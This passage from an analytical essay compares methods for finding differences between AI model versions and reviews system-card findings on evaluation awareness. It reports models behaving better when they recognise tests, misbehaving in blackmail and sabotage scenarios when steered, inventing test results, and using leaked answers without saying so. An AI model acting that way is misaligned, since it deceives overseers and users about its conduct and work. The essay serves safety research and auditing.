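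Matching a third of the 52 beliefs is a good result for one pass over generic text, but Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list they already had. Some matches are loose, such as "math" for the belief that reward models like answers reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor without the list would learn only that something about mathematics had changed.

### Do internal methods earn their cost?

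Comparing outputs takes much less compute. If a diffing agent uses one prompt per turn, 50 runs need at most 2,500 answers from each model, whereas each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons took about 500,000 queries to Claude, in addition to training the crosscoder.

Kempf's results don't settle whether using the models' internals is worth the extra effort, though the paper's title might suggest otherwise. They show that a language model reading two sets of answers does about as well as an SAE applied to Llama's activations on the same answers. Kocher's team provides more relevant evidence by comparing Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which, unlike Kempf's SAE, uses the internals of the models being compared. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and was more helpful to an AI agent trying to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. ItTo still did better when the training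 data contained twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. But the lens is a simple tool that relies on average differences, and a crosscoder or diff-SAE might have done better.

The main argument for internal methods is that some differences between models never appear in their output. A newer model might behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test, and if it doesn't say so, comparing answers will show only an improvement. Anthropic's amplified examples suggest this concern is realistic. In one scenario, the amplified model remarked that it might be in a test but Sonnet 4.5 didn't, so some trace of the idea was probably already in Sonnet 4.5's logits.

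However, internal methods also depend on the text researchers choose. For example, a latent for a backdoor's trigger won't be active if no text contains the trigger. Internal methods have an advantage when a model represents something without writing it, but a much smaller one when nothing prompts the model to represent it. Researchers could compare the approaches fairly by giving a diffing agent and a crosscoder the same two models, with a planted difference that seldom shows in the answers, and seeing what each finds with the same resources.

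Jiralerspong and Bricken present crosscoders as a first step towards discovering differences, to use alongside behavioural tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Starting with behaviour may often be more practical. If a diffing agent finds that a new model complies with requests its predecessor refused, researchers can look for the latents that respond to those requests. This is a much smaller task than reading thousands of latents that might not explain any change in behaviour.

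## Internal comparisons in developers' reports on new models

Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour and internals before releasing it in 2025. As training went on, the model said increasingly often that it was probably being tested. Models that say this rarely do anything harmful afterwards, so its test results might have looked better than its behaviour in real use. Discarding the answers that mention a test would help only if the model mentioned every test it recognised.

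The researchers therefore looked in the activations for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They reported the results in the model's system card, a document that developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers compared the finished model with an early checkpoint from post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on others. They then ranked its latents by how much their average activation changed between the two versions on eight sets of text. Four sets contained staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Two contained prompts that asked for the model's opinions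 or tested it for flattery. The last two, ordinary documents and chat questions, were controls.

On the staged scenarios, the researchers picked out four latents that had become more active. They respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety. The latent for fake or suspicious content rose the most on two of the four sets of scenarios and ranked third and fifth on the other two. Very little changed on ordinary documents, and the changes on chat questions mostly concerned the format of a conversation. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise there.

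Choosing latents from these rankings involves judgement. The same top-ten lists include latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in data files, and none of the four chosen latents simply means "this is a test". The researchers also replaced the automatic labels of all four with their own.

Steering gave firmer evidence. The researchers subtracted 14 directions from the model's activations, one at a time. These were the four latents, six related ones, and four directions that contrast prompts about tests or fiction with prompts about real situations. On the main set of staged scenarios, every direction made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave:

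| Scenarios | Mentions a test, no steering | Misbehaves, no steering | Misbehaves, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Subtracting ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour on the honeypots, so the misbehaviour from subtracting the four latents wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. But Anthropic acknowledges that steering may still have impaired the model's reasoning. Without steering, the four latents' activations only weakly predicted whether an earlier checkpoint would misbehave in cases where it hadn't mentioned a test.

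Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. The research-sabotage results support this well, because even the steered model misbehaved far less often than Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the gap between 9% and 11% could easily be due to chance. However, Anthropic did not steer Sonnet 4 in this comparison. If Sonnet 4 also recognises some tests, its figures are too favourable, and the real improvement is larger than it appears in the table.

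The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent. Evaluation awareness would then be an existing feature used more heavily rather than a new mechanism. Comparisons that reuse one model's SAE, as this one does, are more likely to find this kind of change than a new feature. The comparison also found no growing latents for deception or secrecy, but the researchers say this doesn't rule out deception.

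### Later system cards

For Claude Opus 4.5, which followed in November 2025, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, the model never trained on scenarios resembling the staged tests. By the end of training, it still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

The researchers again compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. A latent for storytelling prose had the second-largest rise on scenarios about blackmail and about framing someone for a crime. Anthropic calls the significance unclear, but suggests that the model may increasingly treat these scenarios as low-stakes stories or roleplay. That would be similar to the problem in Sonnet 4.5, which also behaved as if nothing real were at stake.

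Steering against evaluation awareness increased misbehaviour less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, and steering in random directions produced part of the same increase. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness matters less in the newer model. This is plausible, but the steering directions and the tests also changed, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar comparison of several post-training checkpoints, which found no particularly concerning patterns. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and latents for AI in science fiction became less active on the staged scenarios. A latent for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active on many kinds of tests, which the card doesn't explain. The card presents selected examples without the rankings included in the two earlier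 cards, so readers can't judge how typical these changes were.

The Opus 4.6 researchers also used an activation oracle, which interprets activations in words, to check whether steering removes evaluation awareness in scenarios about blackmail. Steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about tests, but the oracle still found signs of awareness fairly often. A steered model that behaves well may therefore still recognise the test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

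By September 2026, the published internal analysis was no longer a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, relies on a *natural language autoencoder*. This tool also describes an activation in words. An AI investigator used it on transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, looking for places where the activations did not match the text. In one transcript, the model claimed that a strategy for a browser game had won in its test runs, but the descriptions of its activations indicated that it had run no tests and was inventing the result.

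All the activations in that analysis came from one early checkpoint. Anthropic notes that the problems it found resemble those in earlier models, but this is a comparison of the lists of problems, not of the models' internals.

| New model | Internal comparison | Comparison with earlier releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early and final post-training checkpoints | Behaviour and logits |
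| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several post-training checkpoints | Behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Several post-training checkpoints | Behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None (one early checkpoint examined) | Behaviour |

None of these four analyses compared the new model's internals with those of the previous release. They show how a model changed during part of its own training, so anything that arose in pretraining or before the earliest checkpoint wouldn't appear as a change. Using checkpoints as the baseline is understandable, because they are much easier to compare than separate releases.

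Outsiders also lack details they need to judge the comparisons. The account of the Sonnet 4.5 comparison omits the size of the SAE and how far post-training had progressed at the early checkpoint.

Research from other developers also lacks internal comparisons between a newly released model and its predecessor. Google DeepMind's diffing agents compared successive Gemini models only through their outputs. OpenAI compared internals in its work on emergent misalignment, but the newer models were fine-tuned for research purposes.

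### Using a predecessor as a safety reference

Suppose a developer has tested a model thoroughly and people have used it for months without serious trouble. If its successor differs in only a few harmless ways, most of the earlier evidence should still apply. The successor would then need less scrutiny than an unfamiliar model, and testers could concentrate on what changed.

Anthropic already uses a version of this argument, based mainly on capabilities and behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, argues that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low", so it gave Opus 5 the same rating.

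The card adds that Anthropic may skip some of the most laborious investigations, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Opus 5 still went through an extensive behavioural audit, so the comparison reduced the need for scrutiny only in some areas.

The argument is fairly strong for dangerous capabilities. If a more capable model with similar safeguards doesn't help people build weapons, a less capable one probably won't either. The argument is much weaker for alignment, because a less capable model can still be less honest or more willing to break rules.

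One objection to comparing a model with its predecessor is that the comparison misses flaws they share. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose files contained the solution, and checked whether they told the user where their answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. This rate was lower than Opus 5's and not significantly different from Mythos 5's, so a tester who looked only for changes between the two Mythos models would have found little to report.

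Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose a model refuses 90% of burglars' questions about locks, and each new release refuses 2 percentage points fewer. If the developer tests each release on 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two releases is about 2 points, so no single comparison would look alarming. After six releases the rate would be 78%, more than five standard errors below the original model's. Small changes inside the models, such as a direction that rotates slightly with each release, could add up in the same way.

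Finally, the developer may have misjudged the predecessor. Less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" in a risk report covering all of its models. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The Mythos 5.1 card says that the new model didn't raise the risk further, but any rating that relied on the predecessor as a reference point should have become less certain because of the change.

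A risk rating may also depend on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", partly because of the company's internal monitoring and security controls. A successor with similar aims but a greater ability to evade monitoring wouldn't deserve the same rating.

### Older baselines and direct audits

Defenders of the approach can reply that a developer should compare each new model with several older ones. In the lock example, keeping the original model as a fixed baseline would expose the decline. Using several baselines also prevents a developer from choosing only the one that makes the new model look good. In its automated behavioural audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5, so a comparison with only one of them would have been misleading.

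Comparing a new model with older ones doesn't help testers find a flaw that all the models share. To find one, they have to audit the new model directly and decide what behaviour is acceptable in absolute terms. Testers used the leaked-answer test to audit behaviour this way, and the natural language autoencoder to audit internals, which exposed the invented test runs. Anthropic also monitored activations directly on transcripts from reinforcement learning when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

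Direct audits can also mislead, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Comparing checkpoints helped to expose that problem and led the researchers to investigate further. Predecessors and earlier checkpoints seem most useful for prompting such investigation, since they can show testers where to look first. A small difference is a poor reason to skip direct tests of the new model.

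### Cost and access

Comparing the internals of two separately trained releases would cost more than reusing one SAE across checkpoints. A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for each model, so for two models of equal width it has about

parameters = 4 × activation length × number of latents

A crosscoder with 131,072 latents and activations 4,096 numbers long, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, has about 2.1 billion parameters. Developers rarely disclose the dimensions of frontier models. If the activations were 16,384 numbers long and the dictionary had 10 million latents, the crosscoder would have about 655 billion parameters. It would take up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and cover only one layer.

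The developer would also have to run both models on enough text to train the dictionary. For just 100 million tokens, the activations from that one layer would take up about 6.6 terabytes, and a dictionary that large would probably need far more text. A developer that can train a frontier model presumably has the resources for this, but repeating it for several layers, seeds and older baselines would multiply the compute and storage needed. A smaller dictionary would need less of both, but would be more likely to miss rare features.

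Outside assessors need activations from both models, and for closed models only the developer can supply them. Handing over the weights would make theft more likely, so a developer might instead run both models on text that the assessors choose and share the activations. The assessors would then have to trust that the developer had run the right models. The developer also has to keep the older model available for these comparisons, even if the public can no longer use it.

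In practice, external testers can have much narrower access. Anthropic gave an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which tested it for eight days. The institute compared the model's behaviour with Sonnet 4.5's and found no sabotage of safety research by either. When the models answered without reasoning first, Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5%. But the version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic released mentioned tests somewhat more often than the checkpoint did. Assessors who want to know what changed between two releases therefore need access to both the predecessor and the final version of the new model.
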